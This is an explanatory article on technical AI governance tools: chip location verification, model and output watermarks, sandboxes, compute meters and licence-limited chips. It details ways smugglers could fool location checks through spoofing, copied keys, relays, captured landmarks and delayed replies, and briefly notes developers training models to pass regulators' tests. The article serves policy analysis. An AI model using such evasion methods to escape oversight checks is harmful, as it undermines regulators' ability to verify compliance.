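# Technologies for governing AI: chips that report their location, model watermarks and secure testing for regulators

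## What are these technologies, and what would each let a government do?

Technologies for AI governance are tools for checking whether the people who build, buy or sell artificial intelligence obey the rules. Three of them are AI chips (processors built for training or running large AI models) that report their location, watermarks that identify an AI model or the text and images it produces, and secure settings where regulators can test AI systems. Researchers call the wider field technical AI governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a catalogue of the field's unsolved questions, defines it as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI.

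### Rules that run ahead of the tools

A government can forbid the export of a chip, order companies to label AI-generated pictures, or demand a safety test before a model goes on sale. Checking whether anyone complies requires technical tools, and in 2024 many of these did not exist. Reuel, Soder and colleagues described this gap early on in *Position* (2024), which compared the technical abilities assumed in AI laws and policy documents from the EU, the US and China with what researchers could actually do.

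The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the developer must then notify the European Commission. A developer can do that easily, but Reuel and colleagues pointed out that no method existed for the Commission to verify from outside that somebody was training a large model. They found similar gaps elsewhere. Both the AI Act and a 2023 US executive order (which President Trump revoked in January 2025) required developers to test their most powerful models, yet nobody had devised a test for many kinds of risk. The executive order also sought ways to detect AI-generated content, but detectors did badly in every medium when the content carried no mark.

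The paper argues that technology alone cannot settle how to govern AI, and it gives almost as much space to staff as to tools. It cites American figures in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs chose government careers, while more than 65% went to industry.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reported in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) that US officials enforcing export controls had no reliable way of knowing who held an AI chip once it had left the country. A smuggler could set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators might need years to expose it. A government that cannot tell smugglers from honest buyers has to restrict them all, so a working check could let it loosen some rules as well as enforce them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025),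 O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues expect that trustworthy location reports would make it easier to keep selling chips to countries that are neither allies nor adversaries. They doubt, however, that governments would roll back existing controls without an extremely high level of confidence.

Progress since 2024 has been most visible in chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, first offered an optional monitoring service. Its software can estimate which country a chip is in, partly from the time that messages take to reach Nvidia's servers, according to a Reuters report summarised by TechInformed. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the service, called Fleet Intelligence, for cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI computing, known as "neoclouds". It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. By comparison, a single leading developer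 might use over 100,000 chips to train its most advanced systems, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

### A chip licensed for Malaysia

In late 2025 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia's chips into servers, shipped a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips to a customer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte said it had every export permit it needed and a signed agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Malaysia had no specific law against shipping the chips onward. A year later Bloomberg reported that the rack was in a Shanghai data centre.

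Reporters had found the serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte then matched them to its Malaysian shipment, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The company said it did not know how the rack had got to Shanghai and that no American official had contacted it. The permits and contract were in order, and the discovery depended on journalists reading paperwork.

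Location verification means checking that a chip is in the place stated by its owner or on its export licence. In one version, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives the example of a chip bound for Malaysia. A fast enough reply would show that the chip has not gone much farther away. A missing or slow reply would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, a reason to send an inspector. The server can repeat its check for as long as the chip stays in service, while an inspection covers only the day of the visit. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian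 data centre to satisfy inspectors and then sent them to China.

All this depends on the reply coming from the right chip. To prove that it does, engineers use a secret key, a long number that stays inside the chip. The chip combines the key with a message to produce a digital signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this chip signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, without learning the secret key. If each message contains a new random number, a smuggler cannot pass off a recorded reply as a new one.

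Attestation applies the same method to a device's condition, producing a signed statement of which device is answering and what software it runs. In Fleet Intelligence, according to Nvidia, a program on the customer's server collects measurements signed with keys on the chip. The program sends them to an Nvidia service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the chip's firmware (its lowest layer of software) and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

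However, Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors the older Hopper chips but doesn't attest them. Hopper chips include the H100, which vendors in a Shenzhen market were selling openly, according to New York Times reporting that Transformer cites. This limit seems to come from the service more than the chip, because Transformer also reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s.

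Even a perfect location check would cover only part of what export rules forbid. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things a regulator may want to verify: where the chip is, who has acquired it or has access to it, and what it is computing. For example, a forbidden customer can use a chip in Kuala Lumpur over the internet, and a location check would not detect this.

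No real check will be perfect either. It will sometimes flag a chip that is where it should be (a false positive), perhaps because the network was slow, and sometimes miss one that has been moved (a false negative). When violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 chips, of which 100 have been smuggled to China. If it catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise 1,089 alarms, of which 999 are false, so only about one alarm in twelve will lead to a smuggled chip.

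These numbers are invented, but they show why *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), treats an alarm as a lead and pairs the timing system with physical inspections. The paper concludes that the overall idea is feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and useful for generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that it has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

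### A copied model

An AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone with the file can run and alter the model without asking the developer. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Others keep it on their own servers and sell access, so a leak or theft would give outsiders the whole product.

A model watermark is a mark deliberately put into a model's weights or behaviour, which a court or regulator could test for if it suspected that a model had been copied. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to one client under a contract that forbids sharing. Some months later, an unknown company sells a service that behaves much like the developer's model, but claims to have trained its own. The developer might have trained its model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret question. A copy should give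 that answer too, while an independently trained model almost certainly would not. If the developer used a different secret for each client, it could also work out whose copy had leaked.

Governments have an interest in model watermarks beyond settling commercial disputes. The 2023 executive order called for developers to report who owned and possessed the weights of powerful models and how they protected them. Reuel and colleagues noted that keeping weights from leaking had already proved difficult, and that a watermark could help trace a leaked model to its source. They judged the technique underexplored and not ready for production.

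A model watermark is evidence of where a model came from, and a rule on stolen weights or licensing needs that evidence. People often confuse it with an output watermark, which is a hidden statistical signal in the text, images, audio or video that a model generates. A labelling law needs output watermarks, because they help readers and social networks recognise AI-made content.

The watermark in a model's outputs can also be lost while the one in the model itself survives. If the developer's own software adds the signal to each picture after the model has produced it, someone who obtains the weights can run them without that software and get unmarked pictures. Similarly, a student who rewrites an AI-generated essay may destroy the signal in the text without affecting the model. False positives are harmful with either kind of watermark because they lead to false accusations of cheating or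 theft.

### A medical AI tested before sale

A company might develop software that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays. Before hospitals buy it, a health regulator would want to know how it performs on patients unlike those in its training data. Someone would probably suggest a "sandbox", a term with two meanings.

A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which firms test a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. It doesn't require any special computer. For the X-ray software, the regulator and the company might agree that two hospitals will use it for six months, that a radiologist will review every result, and that the company can file some paperwork later. The company gets experience with real patients, and the regulator gets evidence before deciding whether to approve the software.

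To an engineer, a sandbox is an isolated part of a computer system where a program can run without affecting anything outside. A secure test environment also prevents the regulator from copying the company's weights and the company from seeing the regulator's test cases, which it could use to train the software to pass. Containment matters far more for a model that can write and run its own code than for a program that reads X-rays. A regulator can have the legal scheme without the technical environment, or the reverse, so a law that promises "sandboxes" may provide only supervision and advice.

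The technical kind relies mainly on confidential computing, hardware that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator while they are in use. Ordinary encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt the file to work on it, and whoever runs the machine could then read it. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the file in a protected area that the operator cannot look into.

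Large models also need a graphics processor, or GPU, so the protection has to cover two chips. In the version Intel describes, the protected area on the main processor and the GPU exchange keys to create an encrypted channel, and each supplies attestation evidence. Intel's service verifies the processor's evidence and passes the GPU's to Nvidia to check. In a regulator's test, both checks would have to pass before the company released the key to its weights and the regulator released the key to its test cases.

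O'Gara and colleagues see this as a way for auditors to evaluate a model without direct access to its weights, and they list protection against physical tampering among the open problems. CNAS also warned that makers of commercial security hardware do not usually design it to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip. That weakness is probably worse for location checks than for testing, because a smuggler can spend months tampering with a chip, while a regulator can put the test machine in a building that neither side controls.

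### How ready each tool is

A tool's readiness can be roughly divided into four stages. At the idea stage, the tool exists only as a design. At the prototype stage, it works in a demonstration its makers control. At the pilot stage, a limited number of outside users depend on it under real conditions. In general use, any organisation that needs the tool can get it and rely on it.

Data-centre operators can already use Fleet Intelligence, free of charge, to watch their chips for overheating and faults. As a check on smuggling, it is closer to a pilot, and CSET recommends a period of testing before BIS prescribes any single method. Congress may not leave much time for that testing. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to add the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking or inventory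 monitoring for exported AI chips, to the annual defence bill.

The ratings below are approximate and refer to each tool's use in enforcing or informing rules.

| Tool | What it would let a government do | Who must cooperate | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location verification | Find exported chips that have left their permitted country | Chip designer, chip owner, operator of the timing servers | Pilot |
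| Model watermark | Trace a leaked or copied model to its source | Developer, before releasing the model | Prototype |
| Output watermark | Check whether AI-made content carries the required mark | Developer, and the platforms that run detectors | General use at some developers, absent at others |
| Regulatory sandbox | Observe a product in supervised use before deciding on approval | Regulator with the legal power, and a willing firm | Pilot schemes in some countries |
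| Secure test environment | Test a model without taking its weights or revealing the test | Developer, regulator, hardware maker | Prototype, built on commercial hardware |

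## How can a chip report where it is, and how can the report be falsified?

Phones and ships usually find their position with GPS, a group of American satellites that broadcast timing signals. A receiver compares when the signals arrive and calculates where it is, usually to within 3 to 100 metres. GPS would be unsuitable for AI chips. They run inside data centres, whose walls often block satellite signals, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out. An aerial on the roof might solve that problem, but the owner of a smuggled chip also wants to falsify its location. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, so the owner could transmit imitations that make a chip in Shanghai calculate that it is in Malaysia.

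IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne, cites researchers who built such an attack for about $200. Another team steered an $80 million yacht off course while the ship's instruments showed nothing wrong. Systems that locate a device by its internet address or nearby mobile-phone masts are about as weak, and one researcher fooled one for less than $120.

Some satellite signals are harder to fake. The US military encrypts some of its own, and Europe's Galileo satellites let a receiver check whether a signal is genuine. O'Gara and colleagues think satellite methods could be useful for chips close to a restricted border, where accuracy matters most. The data centre would need aerials, and possibly a secure clock near the chip to stop someone recording real signals and replaying them later.

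In ping-based location verification, a trusted server called a landmark sends the chip a message (the "ping") and times the reply, so the chip doesn't calculate its own location. The result is much less precise than GPS, to within 10 to 1,000 km depending on the method and the number of landmarks, but that can be enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China.

### Turning a reply time into a distance

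A check has six steps:

1. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer puts a unique secret key inside it. A register lists the matching public key, the buyer and the place where the chip is supposed to be.
2. A landmark opens an encrypted connection to the chip, sends it a new random number (the challenge) and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
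4. The landmark stops the clock and uses the public key to check that the right chip signed the right number.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
6. The operator compares that distance with the register. If a circle of that radius around the landmark contains no restricted country, the chip passes.

The random number and the signature are needed because ordinary pings are easy to manipulate. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018) describes attacks that made replies seem faster than they were. An attacker who combined these with added delays could fake a position to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen target. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a protocol for proving the location of internet addresses, adds signatures to ordinary ping tools to prevent this kind of tampering. Nobody can prepare a signed answer before seeing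 the random number, so nobody can send one early. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the landmark can time the whole exchange.

The formula for the fifth step is:

distance ≤ speed × (round-trip time − processing time) / 2

The division by two accounts for the message travelling to the chip and back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows a distance of up to 100 km. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km in a millisecond, which raises the limit to 150 km, and no signal can travel faster.

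Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum and the chip signed the number instantly, the chip could be no more than 600 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The 4-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but it doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Sumatra, because all three are at least partly within 600 km.

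This example sets the processing time to zero, which is the cautious choice. If the landmark subtracted 3 milliseconds for signing but the chip needed only 1, the circle would be 300 km too small, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A regulator should subtract only the time it is sure the chip needs.

### Why slow replies prove nothing

A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because no signal can travel faster than light. A slow reply could mean that the chip is far away, the network is busy, or the owner is delaying the reply. Messages also take indirect routes. IAPS traced one from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of the direct 7,500 km. In its data, a message between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava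 is about nine times as far from Seoul.

A check can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be, but it can't prove that the chip is somewhere else. Regulators could set a time limit and treat any chip that misses it as unverified, and the owner would then have to explain why. This is fair only if honest owners can usually meet the limit.

IAPS tested the idea on real ping times with a landmark in Osaka. A message from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds each way, so at fibre speed the chip would be within 933 km of Osaka, and so outside China. A message from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which allows up to 4,848 km. Shanghai is about 1,400 km from Osaka, so this limit was more than three times the true distance, but the regulator would still have known that the test had not shown this chip to be outside China.

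But the Tokyo result depends on the assumed speed. At vacuum speed, the same reply allows a circle of 1,400 km, which reaches roughly as far as Shanghai, so an honest owner in Tokyo would fail the check. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought that limits set at vacuum speed might fail honest chips more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would fix this case. In general, a regulator has to choose between a strict limit, which needs more landmarks, and a looser one that a smuggler with an unusually fast connection might beat.

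One fast reply is enough to show that a chip is outside a restricted country. Locating an unknown chip is harder. The reply time to each landmark limits the chip to a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. IAPS expects the first check to be ready for use much sooner. It recommends a few landmarks each for regions far from restricted countries, such as South America and Australia, and roughly one per major city in places like East Asia.

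### How accurate the timing has been

There is still little evidence from real AI chips. IAPS's 2026 guide to verification methods reports a successful but "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips. It gives no distances or error rates, so it doesn't show how often honest chips would fail the check or how well the check resists cheating. An Nvidia official said the location estimates in Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring service, would be about as good as those of other internet-based services, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*.

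The most detailed figures come from Alpay and Alpay, in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (June 2026). They rented GPUs from cloud companies and checked whether the machines were where the companies claimed, using public measurement points with published coordinates as landmarks.

Their first attempt worked poorly. They timed messages from a rented machine to 30 landmarks and used each time to draw a circle around the landmark that should contain the machine. The smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. When they checked 11 candidate cities against the circles, nine failed, including New York and Mumbai. The two that passed were Sofia, where the machine was supposed to be, and Reykjavik.

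The later tests sent messages in the other direction, from many more landmarks to the machine. For a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, 169 landmarks got a reply. Alpay and Alpay discarded one because its reply time was physically impossible for its listed position, probably because the listing was wrong. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The closest landmark got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which at fibre speed means the machine was within 79 km of it. For an older V100, 167 landmarks placed the machine only within 270 km of its claimed site, because the nearest usable landmark was farther away. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations.

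These results show that accuracy depends heavily on having a landmark nearby, but they are less informative about smuggling. The false locations in the first test were mostly on other continents, such as Sydney for a machine in Bulgaria, so they were easy to rule out. Nobody was trying to manipulate the measurements either. In the B200 test, the replies came from an open network port on the rented machine, so they didn't prove that a particular GPU was inside it. The discarded landmark also points to a risk for regulators, because a landmark listed in the wrong place can make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't.

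### Copied keys

Ping-based verification depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If a smuggler copied the key to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer every challenge on time while the chip ran in Shanghai, and the landmark would accurately measure the distance to the computer instead of the chip.

Nvidia's documents say that the key is on the chip itself. James Petrie, a specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that this makes it very small and difficult to remove. An attacker would need highly specialised tools. However, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), citing a white paper that Nvidia published in August 2025, points out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to resist advanced attackers who have physical access to the chip, as smugglers do.

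Physical attacks on confidential computing became more of a practical concern in the autumn of 2025. A team that included researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server to recover secret keys, including attestation keys, from recent Intel and AMD processors. The team also showed that someone with those keys could undermine the protection Nvidia's GPUs offer when used with such processors. Two other attacks that required physical access, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke similar protections on older servers.

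These attacks did not extract the secret key from a GPU, which someone would need to fake a location report. They are still a reason for caution, because attestation had failed on widely used processors. They also affect any location scheme that relies on software running on the main processor, because the owner could change that software and still produce a clean attestation report.

Giving every chip its own key should limit the damage from a copied one, because a smuggler would need 72 successful attacks to copy the identities of a rack of 72 chips. That might deter a small reseller, but it would be less of an obstacle for a government that has a laboratory and wants thousands of chips, particularly if the attack gets cheaper with practice.

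Manufacturers could make the keys harder to reach, for example with tamper-proof enclosures. Another approach is to identify the chip by a feature that nobody can copy.

### Recognising a chip without a key

Small manufacturing variations make every chip slightly different, even from others of the same model. Tee and Happel used these differences as a fingerprint. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they finish, which varies from chip to chip.

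The manufacturer would run the program on every chip before sale and store the results. Later, a landmark would have the chip run it again. If the fingerprint were fixed, a smuggler could record it and replay it, so the program starts from a number, called a seed, that changes the race. The manufacturer would record results for many seeds, and the landmark would use a different one each time.

To test this, Tee and Happel rented 24 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs and ran the program on each one ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For every chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when they took the better match from a pair of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100% for the paired result.

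That is a good result for a first attempt, but a regulator would have to recognise far more than 24 chips. Among 100,000 chips, some would probably have similar fingerprints. Tee and Happel also say they need to test whether a fingerprint stays the same when a chip ages, heats up, is shipped or restarts. If fingerprints changed in transit, every chip that reached its proper destination would trigger a false alarm.

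The program is also slow. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total time before it can calculate a distance. If a smuggler made the program run 1% faster, perhaps by raising the chip's clock speed, it would finish 29 milliseconds sooner. At 100 km per millisecond, the chip could then be 2,900 km farther away without changing the total time, which is more than the 2,600 km between Shenzhen and Singapore. To keep the error below 100 km, the landmark would need a figure for the running time that is accurate to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%.

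Separating the two checks would not fix this. Suppose a landmark first timed a quick signed reply and then asked for a fingerprint with a generous deadline. A computer in Malaysia with a copied key could send the signed reply itself, then forward the fingerprint request to the real chip in Shanghai. A much faster fingerprint would help, because if the program took 3 milliseconds, running it 1% faster would hide only 3 km of distance.

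Alpay and Alpay also developed a fingerprint based on how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. It stayed very stable during six hours of heavy use. They suggest that it would stop an owner from putting a different GPU at the approved site, because the substitute would have different timings. However, they tested it on two different products, and rely on earlier research to claim that it can distinguish two chips of the same model. Their scan of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so timing it from a landmark would run into the same problem as timing Tee and Happel's program.

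Neither program is ready to replace keys, but a fingerprint could be useful as a second check, since a smuggler would have to copy the key and also keep the real chip connected to answer fingerprint requests. Tee and Happel propose developing many different fingerprint programs, so that an attacker who has beaten the known ones cannot be sure what the next request will contain.

### Relays and private lines

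A relay is a computer that passes messages between the landmark and the chip. If the chip's key is safe, a relay is not much use to a smuggler. A relay in Malaysia could forward the challenge to a chip in Shanghai, but the signed answer would have to travel back, and the landmark would measure the extra delay. The relay also couldn't get a valid answer from a legitimate chip in Malaysia, because that chip would sign with a different key. A relay becomes dangerous when the check uses no key, or when the smuggler has already copied one.

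A smuggler might instead try to make the signal travel faster. Internet traffic usually travels much slower than physics allows, so an operator who bases the time limit on typical internet speeds leaves room for cheating. Dark fibre, spare optical cable that companies rent out, avoids most of the detours and congestion. IAPS estimated very roughly that a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Many likely buyers already have access to such lines.

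Signals sent over dark fibre can't exceed a limit set at the speed of light in fibre. Radio or laser signals could, in principle, because they travel almost as fast as light in a vacuum. IAPS doubts that this would be easy, since converting the signal at each end takes time. If it became a problem, the operator could calculate distances using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, but more chips reporting their true location would then fail the check.

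How much this matters depends on the distance to the border. No private line can carry a signal from Shenzhen to Singapore and back in 4 milliseconds. But Kaliningrad and Gdansk are only about 100 km apart, and light can make that round trip in 0.67 milliseconds. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need a reply faster than that. The fastest reply in Alpay and Alpay's B200 test took 0.79 milliseconds, which would have been too slow. A regulator would probably have to put a landmark inside the same data centre as the chip, or rely on other evidence.

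Operators can also defend against false reports by taking many measurements from many landmarks, which makes it harder to keep up a consistent false position. They can look at the route the messages took and ask internet providers to confirm it. O'Gara and colleagues regard these as supporting evidence and warn that an internet provider might be working with the smuggler.

### Captured landmarks

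A landmark is an ordinary server with a clock, and someone could break into it. An attacker who changed its clock or software could make it report a fast reply from a chip thousands of kilometres away. Jiang and colleagues (2021), cited by Brass and Aarne, found that an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift a device's apparent position by about 700 km.

Adding honest landmarks may not expose a dishonest one. Suppose a captured landmark in Malaysia reports a reply in 1 millisecond from a chip that is really in Shanghai. Honest landmarks in Singapore and Thailand would get slow replies, but these wouldn't contradict the false report because slow replies are compatible with any location. The operator would have to require fast replies from at least two landmarks under separate control. An honest landmark near Shanghai might expose the false report if it got a fast reply,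 but the chip's owner could prevent that by delaying the reply.

*BFT-PoLoc* statistically combines measurements from many landmarks so that the result should remain reliable even if a large fraction of them are dishonest, a property called Byzantine fault tolerance. This should make it much harder to fake a position by capturing a few servers, although the method depends on having enough honest landmarks in the right places.

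A landmark's location also affects its security. A landmark inside China would give more precise results for chips in or near China, but the Chinese government could easily reach it. Landmarks used only to show that chips are outside restricted countries can stay in countries the operator trusts. IAPS recommends locked racks and servers that can run only necessary software. O'Gara and colleagues add that attackers could disable landmarks by flooding them with traffic, which would make even chips with truthful reports fail the location check, so the network needs spare capacity.

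### Delayed replies and silence

Delaying replies is the easiest attack, and it does the most damage when a system tries to work out a chip's exact position. Gill and colleagues (2010), whose experiments IAPS cites, moved a device's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Delaying every reply equally enlarges the area where the chip could be, but an attacker who knows where the landmarks are can delay some replies more than others to move the chip's apparent position to a chosen place.

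Adding delay doesn't help much against a simple time limit. If the owner needs to prove that a chip is within 600 km of Singapore, any delay makes the proof harder. The operator treats the slow reply as a failure and asks for an explanation. A sudden slowdown in a chip's replies also deserves attention, because somebody may have moved the chip. Some slowdowns will be innocent, though, because data centres do change their internet connections.

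A register lets the operator check a chip's reported location against its registered site. A smuggler then has to make the chip appear to be at that site, rather than just make it plausible that the chip is somewhere outside China. To do this, the smuggler would need to acquire chips registered close to their real destination, which is much harder to do in large numbers. IAPS suggests that BIS, the US export-control agency, could set up such a register.

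A smuggler can also avoid reporting a location, because a chip can't reply if it is switched off, in a shipping container or disconnected from the internet. According to IAPS's 2026 guide, the method gives little information between export and installation, so it would not detect a diversion in transit. This gap is serious because a smuggler may never install the chips in the approved country.

The operator can notice when chips fail to report. If an exporter has registered 1,000 chips and only 600 have responded within, say, 60 days of delivery, someone should ask about the other 400 or send an inspector. The deadline limits how long a diversion stays hidden, but it doesn't recover the chips.

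Some chips will stop reporting their location simply because they break. The guide cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American research centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. At that rate, about 450 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would stop reporting each year. Owners could report replacements in advance, but a smuggler could report stolen chips as broken, so the operator might ask for the broken chips back.

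Some data centres keep their most sensitive machines off the internet to protect them from hackers, a practice known as air-gapping. O'Gara and colleagues list how to verify the location of air-gapped chips as an open question. A landmark inside the building might work, but somebody would have to guard it against the chip's owner.

The owner's attitude also matters most when chips don't respond to pings. A company that sells to American customers would not want to explain hundreds of missing chips, so even an imperfect check may deter it, but a military laboratory that doesn't mind getting caught can ignore the pings. Location verification alone will not stop that laboratory from using the chips, though it could help investigators find the company that supplied them.

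### What the system would cost

IAPS has published two very different cost estimates. Its 2024 paper estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Its 2026 guide puts the firmware alone at under $1 million and adds $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks. The guide cites the 2024 paper for its figures, but that paper contains only the lower estimate.

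The number of landmarks explains part of the difference. The 2024 paper assumed that several dozen landmark servers at most would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries. It estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called these figures extremely tentative. At those prices, 40 servers would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years.

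The higher figure matches an IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. A network of that size could do more than exclude a few countries, since earlier research cited by AI Frontiers suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. The yearly price per server is also nearly four times the highest running cost in the 2024 paper. It might include the guards, maintenance and security checks that a server needs if people have a strong reason to attack it. The 2024 paper may have underestimated those costs.

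Either estimate is small next to the value of the chips. Spread over 100,000 chips, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is $25 to $125 per chip. The operator could reduce the cost by renting space on existing cloud servers or by starting with the countries where smuggling is most common. IAPS has estimated that a systematic firmware update could be ready in as little as six months, according to Transformer.

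These estimates cover firmware and servers but not the people who would investigate failed checks. If 1% of 100,000 chips failed each year for innocent reasons, investigators would have 1,000 cases. At an illustrative $2,000 per case, that would add $2 million a year, more than the whole 2024 estimate.

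## What more could a chip be made to report or enforce?

Location checks don't show what a chip is computing or for whom, so researchers have proposed additional functions. The least intrusive is a meter that counts calculations. More intrusive proposals would limit how many chips can work together, make chips stop when a licence expires, or seal each chip in a box with a processor that checks its work against a set of rules.

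### Counting calculations

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, and a chip could keep a running total, much as an electricity meter does. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, but chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is:

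10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

This is about three times the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold in the EU's AI Act, which the company would cross after 29 days. The EU, the US and the UK still have no independent technical way to check the company's own figure, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

Part of the meter already exists in Nvidia's H100, which has counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic between chips. Nvidia designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. A more trustworthy meter would sign each reading with the chip's secret key. If a reading was missing or too high, the chip would keep working and the regulator would investigate. Some proposals go further and would make the chip stop once it reaches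 a fixed total.

Working out which readings belong together is harder. Each chip in the example performs 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, less than a three-thousandth of the EU threshold, so no single reading would look unusual. The threshold applies to each model, so the company could claim that its chips had trained ten separate models, each well below the limit. A meter would also count a weather simulation the same way as AI training. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

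### Limiting how many chips can work together

Developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting. A regulator could therefore limit the training of large models by allowing fast connections only within small groups of chips.

BIS, the US export-control agency, has asked for comments on limiting a chip to less than 1 gigabyte a second when it communicates outside an approved group. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a similar "fixed set" of chips that could exchange data at full speed. The manufacturer might sign a list of approved partners for each chip, and two chips would prove their identities before opening a fast connection. If the check failed, the connection would stay slow but both chips would still work.

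At the same speed and utilisation as in the example, a group limited to 256 chips would need about three years to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It could still do a lot of useful work, such as running a finished model for customers.

The main weakness of limiting communication speed is that developers are learning to train models with much less communication. According to research that Ansari cites, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. These models are small, and it is unclear whether the method can work for the most advanced ones. But a limit of 1 gigabyte a second would not stop this kind of training, because most internet connections are slower than that. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would prevent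 the largest training runs without also disrupting legitimate scientific computing.

### Licences that run out

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a security module on each data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was up to date and, where required, its operating licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically.

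Ansari describes a detailed design by James Petrie, which would work roughly like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, which its owner sends to the licensor.
2. The licensor checks that the owner is entitled to use the chip, signs the number with a secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds to its usage allowance.
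4. The allowance falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops.

As in a location check, the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signature. Petrie would put thousands of these checking circuits on each chip, and each would control a different piece of essential logic. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use only about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 per circuit may be too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

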